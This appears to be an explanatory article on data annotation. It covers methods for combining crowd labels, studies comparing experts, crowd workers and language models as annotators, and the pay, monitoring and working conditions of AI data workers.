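A simple majority vote gives careless and careful workers equal weight. *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (2016) proved, for a simple model of two-way choices, that this is the best way to combine labels only if all the workers are equally accurate. If three workers are right 65%, 80% and 95% of the time, their majority is right 91% of the time, so the client would do better to use only the best worker's labels.

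But a client who lacks the correct answers can't directly measure who is best. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way round this for patient records, where nobody knew the true answer. Their method works in a loop:

1. Guess the true labels, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each worker's answers with those guesses to estimate how often the worker makes each kind of mistake.
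3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each possible label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results barely change.

Suppose the majority first concludes that 20 of 100 streets ban vans, and worker C marked a ban on 18 of those 20. Step 2 then estimates that C spots 90% of bans. The table gives the estimates for all three workers and their answers for one street. The estimates use numbers from a worked example by Passonneau and Carpenter.

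| Worker | Answers "banned" when vans are banned | Answers "banned" when vans are allowed | Answer for this street |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Banned |
| B | 65% | 30% | Banned |
| C | 90% | 20% | Allowed |

The majority answer is "banned". To check it, step 3 multiplies the share of streets of each type by the chance that A, B and C would give these answers:

- Banned: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
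- Allowed: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability of a ban is 0.00975 divided by the sum of the two numbers, or 11%. It is this low because bans are uncommon, A and B often report bans that don't exist, and C rarely misses a real one. Even if half of all streets had bans, the probability would be 34%. C's answer for this street at first counted as a mistake, but in the next round it counts mostly as correct.

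The method gives no weight to a worker who marks every street as banned, because that worker's answers are the same whatever the sign says. It can even use the answers of someone who is nearly always wrong, by reversing them, as long as most of the other workers are honest.

The method needs several labels per item. With only one, its initial guess is that worker's answer, so every worker appears perfect. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, note that clients rarely buy more than three to five labels per item, and that with so few, the method improves only slightly on a majority vote.

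The original method also assumes that a worker is equally likely to err on every item of the same type. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds the difficulty of each item to the model. Neither version can recover an answer that no worker gave. If everyone misreads *Anlieger frei*, the original method counts the misreading as strong evidence of a ban and rates the workers as reliable. Kohli tested both the original method and accuracy-weighted voting on the AI judges. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's real accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

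### More items or more labels per item

Random mistakes matter less in training data than on a map, so a client building a training set may do better to label more items, once each. For $700, the client can buy seven labels each for 1,000 photographs or one label each for 7,000. The smaller set has far fewer errors, but the larger one contains more kinds of streets, weather and signs.

Sheng and colleagues compared relabelling existing examples with labelling new ones on twelve datasets, flipping correct labels at random. On a mushroom dataset, relabelling 100 existing examples was better than adding new ones when labels were right 60% of the time. New examples were better when labels were right 80% of the time and there were only 50 examples to start with. The first few hundred examples improve a model a lot, so repeated labels are worth buying only once new examples have begun to help less.

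The choice also depends on the cost of getting an unlabelled example. If each photograph costs $1.00 to take, $1,700 pays for 1,000 photographs with seven labels each or 1,545 with one. With seven labels, the client gets about a third fewer photographs, but the error rate falls from 20% to 3.3%. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, an example cost three times as much as a label, and labels were right 60% of the time. For the same money, buying five labels per example produced better models than buying one on eleven of the twelve datasets and tied on the other.

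Khetan and colleagues make a stronger case for labelling once. Their method trains a model on the single labels, then compares each worker's labels with the model's predictions. A worker who often contradicts the model is probably careless, so their labels count for less in the next round of training. In theory, one label per example is best if unlabelled examples are free and workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. In their experiments, labelling once was also best with much less accurate workers, including a simulated group in which only about a fifth were reliable and the rest guessed.

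They also tested the method on real labels from people who had marked which of 80 kinds of object appeared in photographs. With a fixed budget of 35,000 labels, one label per photograph was again best. When they used all the labels, about nine per photograph, a model trained on majority votes scored 0.433 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their method raised the score to 0.451, but training on the dataset's final, corrected labels raised it considerably more, to 0.512.

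The case for single labels relies on mistakes being random. A model trained on 7,000 photographs will learn to misread *Anlieger frei* if the workers who labelled them do, and paying the same workers to label more photographs would only reinforce the error. Sheng and colleagues acknowledged that real workers' errors would be correlated, unlike those in their simulation.

### Easy and hard items

Buying the same number of labels for every item wastes money on easy ones. *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (Chen, Lin and Zhou, 2014) illustrates this with three items. The first has two "yes" labels, the second has one "yes" and one "no", and the third has a single "yes". The client can afford one more label. If every level of difficulty is equally likely beforehand, buying it for the second item raises the chance of getting that item right from 50% to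 about 69%. Buying it for either of the others would bring no expected gain, because one more vote could not outweigh the existing ones.

However, a client with a limited budget does better to set aside items that stay split and spend the money where a few labels will settle the answer. Chen and colleagues use the example of deciding from a photograph whether someone is an adult. Nearly everyone will agree about a 30-year-old, but a person of 17 or 19 could divide workers almost evenly, however many the client asks.

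A split vote is also a poor measure of uncertainty when workers are unreliable. Sheng and colleagues point out that if workers are right 60% of the time, 600 "yes" votes and 400 "no" votes are the expected result when the answer is "yes". A rule that always picks the items with the most divided votes would keep buying labels for this one, and would never return to an item on which the first three workers made the same mistake. Their best rule combined uncertainty about the labels with the uncertainty of a model trained on the data so far. Across the twelve datasets, the models' average accuracy was 79.5% with this rule, compared with 73.7% when labels were spread evenly.

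Software can identify some difficult items before anyone labels them. Sameki and colleagues trained a program to predict how many workers should label each tweet about the 2016 US presidential candidates, partly from signs of sarcasm such as quotation marks and words in capitals. For 1,000 new tweets, this method used 3,561 labels and reached 77% accuracy. Seven labels per tweet would have reached 80%, so the researchers report a 49% saving in labels for a loss of three percentage points. But five labels per tweet would have reached 78%, which reduces the saving to 29% and the loss to one point.

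Clients can also mix different kinds of label. *Full or Weak annotations?* (Gamazo Tejero, Zinkernagel and colleagues, 2023) reports that outlining everything in an image takes over 200 seconds on average, while naming its contents is roughly 100 times cheaper. Models that draw outlines can learn from both. The best mix depends on the images and nobody knows it in advance, so the researchers spend the budget in instalments. After each one, they train models on different mixtures of the labels bought so far and use the results to decide what to buy next.

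### Where voting has no meaning

Voting requires a short list of possible answers, one of which is correct. If seven people each summarise a contract, they will write seven different summaries, so there is no majority. If laypeople then vote for the best summary, they might well choose a readable one that leaves out the penalty clause. For writing, it usually makes more sense to pay a second person to criticise and correct the text, as the video-captioning project did.

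Open-ended tasks, where workers choose their own words or mark any number of things, fall in between. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) found that extra workers improved majority votes on tasks with a fixed set of answers. Extra workers helped less on open-ended tasks, because opinions split among many possible annotations.

A vote is also misleading when informed people disagree for good reasons, for example about whether a joke is offensive. A 4–3 majority would record the joke as offensive and treat the other three opinions as errors. The Dawid-Skene method would make this worse by giving less weight to people who often hold the minority view. The client can instead keep the 4–3 split and train the model to predict that about 57% of people would object. Paying $1.00 for an expert label instead of $0.10 for a cheap one would add only one more opinion, because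 an expert can't settle the question either.

Sometimes the client wants to know the majority view, as with Apple's search results for "Brest". The most common answer is then correct by definition, if the workers resemble the people who use the map.

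## Experiments comparing experts, crowd workers and language models

The road-sign example used invented prices and accuracy rates, but researchers have measured both on real tasks. In 2008 Snow, O'Connor and colleagues showed that the combined labels of several non-experts could rival an expert's on simple language tasks, according to Liu and Hou's *Aggregating Crowd of LLMs for Cost-Effective Data Annotation* (2026). In 2023 Gilardi and colleagues had ChatGPT classify texts without showing it any examples. Its labels matched those of trained annotators more often than crowd workers' labels did, at about one-thirtieth of the cost, according to *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) by Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because the models have changed so much.

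### Opinions in restaurant reviews

*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of annotator on 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the easier of two tasks, annotators identified which aspects the reviewer judged, such as food or service, and whether the opinion was positive or negative. In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that named the aspect.

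Thirty crowd workers labelled 200 sentences each, so each sentence had three labels per task. Students did the same work for course credit. Gemma 3, an openly available language model, labelled each sentence five times, and its majority answer became the label. The expert was a doctoral student who revised labels from an earlier dataset, keeping 1,333, changing 92 and deleting 10.

The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on 924 other sentences, for which two experienced annotators had agreed on reference labels. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. A perfect score is 100.

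| Task and model | Crowd | Students | Gemma 3 | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task, Llama | 85.6 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 86.4 |
| Harder task, Llama | 65.5 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 71.5 |
| Harder task, a smaller model (T5) | 51.3 | 56.8 | 60.7 | 64.0 |
| Harder task, Gemma 3 with 50 examples | 58.6 | 62.3 | 65.6 | 63.4 |

The source of the labels made little difference on the easier task. On the harder one, Llama scored 6 points higher with the expert's labels than with the crowd's, and the smaller model scored almost 13 points higher. Gemma 3 did best with examples it had labelled itself, probably because it was reproducing its own labelling patterns.

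Some of the crowd's poor result may come from the way the researchers combined the labels. If three workers mark "salmon", "grilled salmon" and "the grilled salmon", a vote that requires identical phrases produces no majority, and the label is lost even though all three understood the sentence. The crowd's dataset did contain noticeably fewer labels than the expert's. Besides being skilled, the expert had helped to curate the original dataset, and so knew its conventions better than newcomers could learn them from written instructions and a short video.

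Having the crowd label a sentence three times cost about £0.41 (roughly $0.55). Donhauser and colleagues put the cost of a self-hosted model at no more than $0.0025 per sentence. They estimated that GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model that they did not test, would cost about $0.36. A language model can therefore be two hundred times cheaper than a crowd or only about a third cheaper, depending on the model. The expert finished the revision in several hours because most of the labels already existed.

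### Hate speech on TikTok

Hakimi and colleagues tested a cheaper commercial model. The task was to decide whether comments on German political parties' TikTok accounts were hostile to immigrants, which is hard because criticism of immigration policy does not count as hostility. Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 comments. One worker labelled each of 3,800 comments, which served as training data. Three or six workers labelled each of the remaining 1,200, and their majority answer became the reference label. GPT-5.2 and the openly available Qwen3.5 labelled almost 26,000 comments, including the same 5,000.

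People and models answered the same two questions: whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. An earlier version asked for a single overall judgment, and people agreed poorly on it. GPT-5.2 also did worse with one question, apparently because it treated any negative comment that mentioned immigration as hostile.

The researchers used the labels to train four small classifiers, whose F1 scores were as follows:

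| Training labels | Reported cost | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base | german-bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | $316 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4.10 | 76.0 | 73.6 | 72.4 | 73.6 |
| Nearly 25,000 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 77.1 | 75.9 | 75.2 | 71.8 |
| Nearly 25,000 from Qwen3.5 | Own hardware | 74.8 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

With equal numbers of labels, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did about as well as those trained on the workers' labels, or better. With the larger set of GPT-5.2 labels, three of the four classifiers did better than with the human labels. The same six workers had supplied both the human training labels and the reference labels used to test the classifiers, so any habits they shared should have favoured the classifiers trained on their labels. This makes the result a strong one for GPT-5.2.

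Hakimi and colleagues report costs of $0.083 per human label and $0.001 per model label, which slightly overstate GPT-5.2's cost advantage. The human figure is the total bill divided by 5,000 comments, but the workers gave 8,150 labels, so each label cost about 5 cents. At that rate, 3,800 labels cost about $194. GPT-5.2 labelled the whole collection for a seventh of that.

Classifiers trained on human labels raised about two false alarms for every hostile comment they missed. Those trained on GPT-5.2's large set had the same ratio, while those trained on Qwen3.5's labels raised more than three false alarms per miss. Classifiers trained on either model's labels were also more confident when they were wrong. They were over 90% sure of 11–30% of their mistakes with GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% with Qwen3.5's, compared with 2–14% with human labels. A moderation team that reviews only uncertain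 cases would therefore miss more mistakes if its classifier were trained on either model's labels.

Both language models had particular trouble with comments about border control. GPT-5.2 marked them as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did. This barely affected the overall scores, but it could lead a live platform to remove comments that merely argued for border checks.

### Combining small models with a crowd

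A client who already has crowd labels can add labels from small, cheap models instead of starting again. Liu and Hou tested this on an earlier dataset in which annotators labelled pieces of scientific abstracts as background, purpose, method, finding or other. Crowd workers were right 46.4% of the time, the best of twelve small models 81.6%, and GPT-4 83.6%.

Combining the crowd's labels with those of the small models gave 84.0% accuracy, but only with methods that give reliable annotators more weight. A plain majority vote reached 78.1%, lower than the best small model alone. For this dataset, Liu and Hou don't report how the small models did when combined without the crowd, so it is unclear how much the crowd contributed. They say that a group of small models can approach GPT-4's accuracy at 3% of its cost, but a client would also have to pay the crowd. They did not train a further model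 on the combined labels.

*REALM* (2026) describes a method for training a model on crowd labels alone by estimating how reliable each worker is. On a dataset of attacks in Wikipedia comments, half of the workers agreed with the correct labels barely more often than chance. The model trained on the workers' labels was still right 93.5% of the time, compared with 96.3% for a model trained on the correct labels. The method made no difference on labels from trained raters who were about equally reliable, as expected, because there were no careless workers to discount.

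### Satellite images

*Towards Integrating ChatGPT into Satellite Image Annotation Workflows* (Beck, Kemeter and Dürrbeck, 2025) reports the comparison closest to mapmaking. A specialist and 15 other annotators classified the same satellite images. Some of the 15 were human and some automated, including a version of ChatGPT that accepts images. LMU Munich's *Image Annotation Using GPT* describes the task as sorting industrial land into three classes. The specialist's labels served as the reference.

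The researchers also simulated a system that sends people only the images the model labels with low confidence, much as a cashierless shop does with doubtful purchases. This cut the total cost by more than half with minimal loss of quality. Since the model's labels cost very little, a saving this large probably means that people would check fewer than half of the images.

Confident mistakes would still get through. For example, ChatGPT might take construction vehicles for a sign of industrial activity, an error that *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) mentions. Experts can catch some of these mistakes by also checking a random sample, as they do with clinical trial protocols in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026).

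A map company could use the same approach to label land use or building types. It would not help identify forbidden left turns, because neither ChatGPT nor a specialist can read street signs in satellite images.

For some work with aerial images, an expert may not be worth the extra money either. In *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024), experts and non-experts marked objects in photographs with a resolution of 15 centimetres per pixel. Prior experience made no significant difference. Both groups missed real objects more often than they marked objects that weren't there, and they did better where objects were close together. A map company might therefore gain more from having a second person search sparsely built areas than from hiring an expert.

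### Finding people who know the subject

Paying for expertise does not guarantee getting it. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 people and more than 40 language model set-ups what "they" referred to in Reddit comments. It could mean a group, a specific person or nobody in particular, as in "any expert worth their salt". Hartmann, a linguist, supplied the reference labels, and a colleague's labels closely matched them.

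| Annotators | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best individual person | 95.7% |
| Best language model (Kimi K3) | 94.5% |
| Majority vote of 48 students and self-described experts | 86.2% |
| Local linguistics students, average | 80.8% |
| Crowd workers without claimed expertise, average | 69.0% |
| Crowd workers who claimed expertise, average | 68.5% |

The self-described experts did no better than the other crowd workers. They had ticked a box for skills in "English language", which many may have taken to mean fluency rather than linguistics. Hartmann had chosen the local students for their good results in linguistics courses, and they scored higher although English was not their first language. But there were only seven students, and the difference was not statistically significant.

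The best person made about two mistakes on just under fifty comments. Luck probably helped, since 73 people took part, but the comments also seem to have been hard, because the best language model scored only 89.9% on them. A client who could identify such a person in advance might still prefer them to any model.

Crowd labels cost $41 per 100 comments and the students' labels $69. Hartmann discarded the work of 23 of the 41 self-described experts and concluded that usable crowd labels really cost $93. This figure is misleading because the filter removed people who had done badly on an attention check and then kept only the better half of the rest, so it would have rejected many people however careful they were. It also rejected five of the seven students, so by the same calculation usable student labels would cost about $240. Hartmann gives no price for the language models, arguing that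 AI companies currently sell their services at a loss.

Some of the human mistakes were useful because they exposed a conflict in the instructions. The instructions classed words such as "everyone" as plural, but another rule implied that they referred to nobody in particular. Many people followed the second rule, while the models tended to apply the instructions as written. A model that applies a faulty rule perfectly is scored as fully correct, and the researcher may never notice the fault. Hartmann has since revised the categories.

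### When specialists disagree

Medicine is a harder test because qualified people often disagree. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) compared a panel of physicians with language models in judging whether the same written answers to clinical questions were correct. The strongest models came close to individual physicians' level of agreement, but they also showed bias and rarely declined to judge. If a model always gives a verdict, the hospital or researcher has to guess which verdicts need a second opinion, because the model doesn't flag doubtful cases as a physician can.

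The study also shows why high agreement between graders can be poor evidence of careful grading. Some of the answers came from weak models that were nearly always wrong. Two graders who each marked a random 90% of the answers as wrong, without reading them, would agree 82% of the time. The researchers therefore also calculated how far agreement exceeded chance, and found that this excess was smaller for the weak models.

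Professional annotators outside medicine disagree too. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), an annotation company supplied workers with degrees and at least two years of experience. At least four out of five chose the same label for 89.9% of the items on the easiest of seven tasks, but for only 44.8% on the hardest, even though it had by far the longest instructions.

Language models seem to have difficulty with the same texts as people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 research papers. Models' labels matched people's about as often as people's labels matched one another's, and both rates fell on the less reliable tasks. The 165 crowd workers agreed with the other annotators less often throughout. When a model's label for a difficult text differs from one specialist's, another specialist may still have accepted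 it.

### Experts as the standard

If a study treats an expert's labels as the correct answers, the expert gets a perfect score by definition. Suppose an expert is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a model on 95%, and their mistakes are independent. They give the same answer when both are right (85.5%) or both are wrong (0.5%). The model therefore appears 86% accurate and looks worse than the expert, although it is better. Even a perfect model would score only 90%. A model that tends to make the same mistakes as the expert will look better than it is.

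Beck's satellite study has this weakness because it measures everyone else against one specialist. Donhauser and colleagues reduced the problem by having two people label the test sentences independently and then discuss their differences. On the harder task, their initial labels agreed with an F1 score of only 72, so one expert's labels alone would have been an unreliable standard.

Hakimi and colleagues did the opposite and used an expert to check the crowd. The expert labelled 120 of the test comments without seeing the workers' answers and agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the workers had been unanimous. This is good support for using the crowd's labels as a reference overall, but about one comment in eight is still open to dispute, which is more than enough to affect a difference of two or three points between classifiers.

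Using a language model as the reference is riskier. Liu and Hou treated GPT-4's answers as correct for a second dataset of 12,277 pieces of text. If GPT-4 was as accurate there as on the earlier dataset, about 2,000 of its answers were wrong, and a small model that gave the right answer in those cases was marked wrong. The results on that dataset therefore measure how closely the small models agree with GPT-4 rather than their accuracy.

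### Crowd workers who use language models

A client who pays for human labels may receive a chatbot's answers. Donhauser and colleagues forbade outside help but say they cannot rule out that students or crowd workers used language models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports disabling copying and pasting and adding checks for bots. These measures make cheating less convenient, but a worker can still photograph the screen and click the answer a chatbot suggests.

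None of these studies measured how often workers copied answers from language models. Copying is unlikely to explain the crowd's poor scores, since the models were usually more accurate than the workers and copying from them would have raised the scores. It is a bigger problem for studies that use crowd labels as the reference. If workers consulted ChatGPT, the reference would resemble ChatGPT's answers, and a similar model would look more accurate than it was.

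It also weakens the case for buying several labels, because workers who consult the same chatbot will often repeat its mistakes. For the restaurant reviews, the client would be paying about 55 cents for labels that a self-hosted model could produce for a quarter of a cent.

### Where specialists are still needed

For sorting short texts into a few well-defined categories, a good language model is now usually a better choice than an unvetted crowd. The advantage is largest for common cases. Hartmann estimated that in ordinary text, where "they" nearly always refers to a group, the best model would be right 98.6% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the better human annotators. Newer models have kept improving on this task, and they replaced one person after another in the top ten while Hartmann was preparing the article.

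Specialists are still needed to define the categories, settle borderline cases and produce reference labels. They also have an advantage when a label must follow a precise convention, such as where a phrase begins and ends. That advantage may not last, because the restaurant study used a fairly small model and gave it only 30 examples.

Language models and non-experts can together take over some specialist work. Beck describes a project that collected greenhouse gas figures from company reports. A language model extracted the figures and non-experts resolved the doubtful ones, which left much less work for specialists.

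However, people who review a model's suggestions do not always correct its errors. In another experiment, Beck and two colleagues showed crowd workers emissions figures described as AI-generated. The workers let more errors through when they had to enter the right value themselves. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Workers who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, mainly because they overlooked fewer errors, so choosing sceptical reviewers might work better than paying bonuses.

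There is much less evidence about images, medicine and law. The satellite study tested an early image model, and its cost savings come from a simulation. The medical study is about grading written answers, not diagnosing patients. In law, models have done well on exam questions, but those questions have official answers, unlike a contract clause that two lawyers might read differently.

*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, recommends checking on every new task whether a language model outperforms trained non-experts. This is cheap for TikTok comments, because an expert can label 120 of them in about an hour, though a sample that size gives a result accurate only to within about six percentage points. The same check can be very expensive in medicine. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists and notes that some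 tasks take several hours. At that rate, 120 cases taking two hours each would cost $120,000. This expense may be why researchers have tested language models much more thoroughly on restaurant reviews than on cancer.

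## Working conditions and attempts to change them

A good hourly rate didn't help Katya, the content marketer who trained models for Mercor, very much because the work stopped after two days. Annotators on very different rates have many of the same complaints, including unpaid hours and projects that suddenly disappear.

Outsiders know about these conditions mainly from workers who chose to talk. The most detailed American figures come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Because they shared the survey on social media and through worker networks, people with grievances were probably more likely to answer. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, too many to compare with a sample of this size. The survey's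 percentages can't show how common a problem is among American annotators generally.

Other samples are smaller. *An AI job boom?* (Yang, 2026) describes interviews with ten workers in China and Australia, from fieldwork that is still under way, but doesn't explain how they were recruited. Katya's story first appeared in English in Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next*, a 2026 feature for The Verge and New York Magazine that 凤凰网 later carried in Chinese. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, most of whom asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. Interviews like these can show that a practice exists, but not how many annotators it affects.

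### Unpaid hours

Of the American respondents, 85% had to stay available when there were no tasks. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for work, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time.

The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours, or $435 a week. Three unpaid hours of waiting would reduce the hourly rate to $13.59, and eight would reduce it to $11.76. Both rates are well above the federal minimum wage of $7.25 but below Missouri's, which was $13.75 at the time. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also asked whether respondents had worked out their hourly pay with waiting included. Only 22 had, and about 16 of them believed they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period. People who suspected they were underpaid were probably the most likely to have done the calculation.

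Training also takes up workers' time, and 56% of independent contractors received no pay for it, compared with 10% of full-time employees. Tests to qualify for a job were unpaid for 53% of all respondents, and someone who passed might still get no work. Workers in five countries said that training and meetings at Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelancers, were mostly unpaid, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. Counting all unpaid time, one worker in Portugal estimated real pay at about $4 an hour, and one in the United States estimated less than $5. These are two people's rough guesses, but both are far below any rate that Outlier would be likely to advertise in those countries.

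Time limits have a similar effect. A rater at Telus, a Canadian vendor, described having five minutes to decide whether a YouTube video that could last three hours broke the rules. If the rater took ten minutes, Telus paid for five. At Outlier, a task could expire when its time ran out, leaving the worker unpaid. One former worker had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if the attempt failed, so a safer model would make it harder to get paid.

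Better-paid professionals also do unpaid work, partly because they fear losing their place. Mercor tracked the hours of Chris, a television writer, with the program Insightful. Chris saw colleagues disappear from a project the day after they admitted to running over the time limit. He began reading instructions with the tracker off to look faster, and if he still ran over, he turned it off again and finished the task unpaid.

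A retail specialist coped with shrinking time limits by turning off the tracker and asking chatbots how to write questions that would defeat them. The limit for each task had fallen from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. The client was paying for human expertise but got data partly made by machines. A vendor that cuts its experts' time this way may therefore make its data worse, and neither the vendor nor the client will necessarily notice.

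### Work that stops without warning

Katya's second offer from Mercor arrived on a Sunday evening, and the introductory video call was 45 minutes after she signed. Managers on that project announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and everyone dropped what they were doing to claim some before the tasks ran out. She interrupted meals when a message came. Her third project was almost the same as her first but harder, and it paid $8 an hour less. According to Dzieza, nearly everyone he interviewed had seen requirements grow while time limits and pay shrank, and Mercor replaced people who could not keep up.

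Some well-paid workers make a decent living. In the excerpt of the feature on Longreads, Dzieza writes that this is possible if you "move fast and get lucky" and have the right mix of expertise. But The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or only about $133 each.

The work is irregular partly because developers' needs change. A developer may need a few hundred answers about mine finance and then no more. Vendors could share the risk by paying for cancelled work, as magazines often do when they drop a commissioned article, but contractors now bear most of it. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, heard for five weeks in a row that her project was about to start.

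All ten of Yang's interviewees said they were getting less work as AI advanced, and that the remaining tasks were harder and took longer. Ten people are too few to establish a trend, but this is what one would expect if language models are taking over the simple labelling.

A platform can also suspend one worker while the project continues. In the American survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. Outlier suspended one worker for three months for breaking "community guidelines" and answered the worker's appeal with what looked like a template. A friendly manager eventually restored the account, which led the worker to conclude that software had flagged it and nobody had reviewed the decision. Another worker recalled a colleague who lost access to nearly $1,000 in earnings and waited two years to get the account back.

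### Rejections and unclear standards

The American crowdsourcing platforms in Yang's account generally pay workers when they submit a task, while the Chinese ones often pay only after an assessor approves the result. A worker on a Chinese platform can therefore spend hours on a task and earn nothing if the assessor rejects it. Workers often don't know whether a person or an AI agent assesses their work, and they have little chance to appeal.

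Rejection may be less common than these accounts suggest. In the older Mechanical Turk data, requesters rejected under 1% of the tasks with a known outcome. But a rejection affects more than the pay for one task, because a worker's approval rate determines which later tasks are open to them.

Half of the American respondents found the rules for staying in good standing somewhat unclear, and another 36% found them very unclear. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business described being marked down by a reviewer with no business expertise. Managers suggested that workers raise their average mark by doing more tasks, because appeals took too much labour. The video-captioning project did allow appeals, but it had only about 20 annotators.

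Vendors may also judge workers on tasks without preparing them for those tasks. AWU-CWA and TechEquity write that 87% of respondents regularly get tasks they lack adequate training for. This figure seems to include everyone who did not answer "never", including the 37% who said it happens at least once a month. By a stricter count, 46% said it happened several times a week or more. One rater in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using written guidelines that did not cover many of the answers she saw.

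Unclear standards also affect the product. Google used to encourage its raters to skip specialised answers if they lacked the expertise to judge them. In late 2024 it began telling them to rate the parts they understood. A rater without medical training can then confirm that a medical answer is well written, but may not be able to tell whether it is correct.

### Monitoring

Insightful records working time to the second and monitors everything a contractor does on the computer, according to Dzieza. If Chris stopped typing for a few minutes, he got a message asking whether he had been working, and Mercor could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. Data companies say they need such tools to record hours accurately and to stop people from passing off a chatbot's answers as their own. But the retail specialist could turn the tracker off, so she used chatbots anyway.

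The Vienna-based privacy group noyb objects to a different kind of tracking. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), it announced five complaints against Scale AI on 27 October, two filed in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. The complaints rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. They allege that Outlier placed third-party trackers on workers' devices, required repeated biometric identity checks and did not answer workers' requests for their own data.

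One worker's record of network traffic from 22 May 2026 shows connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and several analytics firms, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The French complaint alleges that one of these tools, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and typing. noyb wants regulators to investigate and consider fines.

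Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said that it discloses its practices, that they require consent, and that its tools verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and ensure accurate payment. Those purposes could explain the face scans, but it is harder to see why they would require a connection to LinkedIn. Consent may also be a weak defence, because the GDPR requires it to be freely given, and someone who must agree in order to earn money may not be free to refuse.

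Scale AI has no main office in the EU, so no single authority will take the lead on noyb's complaints, according to *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026). The four authorities could therefore reach different conclusions about the same platform.

### Disturbing material

Some annotators, such as the Kenyans who labelled text for OpenAI's filter, have to label violent and abusive material so that a model can learn to recognise or avoid it. In the United States, 70% of respondents had been asked to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or change projects, but 11% said they would lose their jobs if they did not sign. A Telus worker who had seen videos of people dying thought that opting out might leave them with no tasks.

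In the survey, 62% of respondents said their employer provided no mental health support, while 22% had access to therapy by phone or video. Only 1% had a cap on the hours they spent with such material. The survey did not measure illness, so it can't show how much harm the work does. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer who works on Google projects through Accenture, proposed limiting these roles to between six months and a year and then moving people to other work at the same pay. Moving them would be difficult for a vendor whose contracts may not last that long.

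Chris and Mimi, the Mercor writers, described a different strain, caused by deadlines and not knowing when the next project would start. Crowd workers face this strain too. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, said people left their computers on overnight and started work at 3 a.m. if well-paid tasks appeared.

### Who answers for the conditions

A person who grades Google's AI may be paid by a staffing firm that supplies workers to GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese group Hitachi that has Google as a client. GlobalLogic uses at least seven such firms. Their temporary staff often get no paid holidays, and their contractors get neither paid holidays nor sick pay. At one staffing firm, the pressure to work faster came from further up the chain. A worker there recalled a manager of Google rating projects warning that everyone had to get faster because the firm had not yet secured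 the next project.

Margarida Silva of SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, tried to map these chains in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*. She found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 data vendors. Her list is probably incomplete because she relied on press reports, union statements and company publications, and she did not inspect conditions at each vendor herself. Amazon, Google and Meta had refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used.

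When workers have sued, Google and Meta have replied that the vendor is the employer. This may be legally correct, but a client can quickly change conditions at a vendor. Google reportedly provided about a fifth of Scale AI's revenue when Meta agreed to buy 49% of the company in June 2025. Google said it would leave, apparently to keep its plans from Meta, and other clients followed. A month later, Scale AI cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. Scale AI told SOMO that no evidence linked Meta's investment to contributors' earnings or opportunities.

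Secrecy clauses make it harder for workers to change their working conditions. Mercor's contractors may not name the client, even to colleagues who have also worked out who it is, and one agreement lets them say only that they provide expertise to a leading AI lab. In public forums they disguise even the projects' code names, so "Raven" becomes "Poe". An American rater complained that such agreements hurt people's résumés because they can't describe the work they have done.

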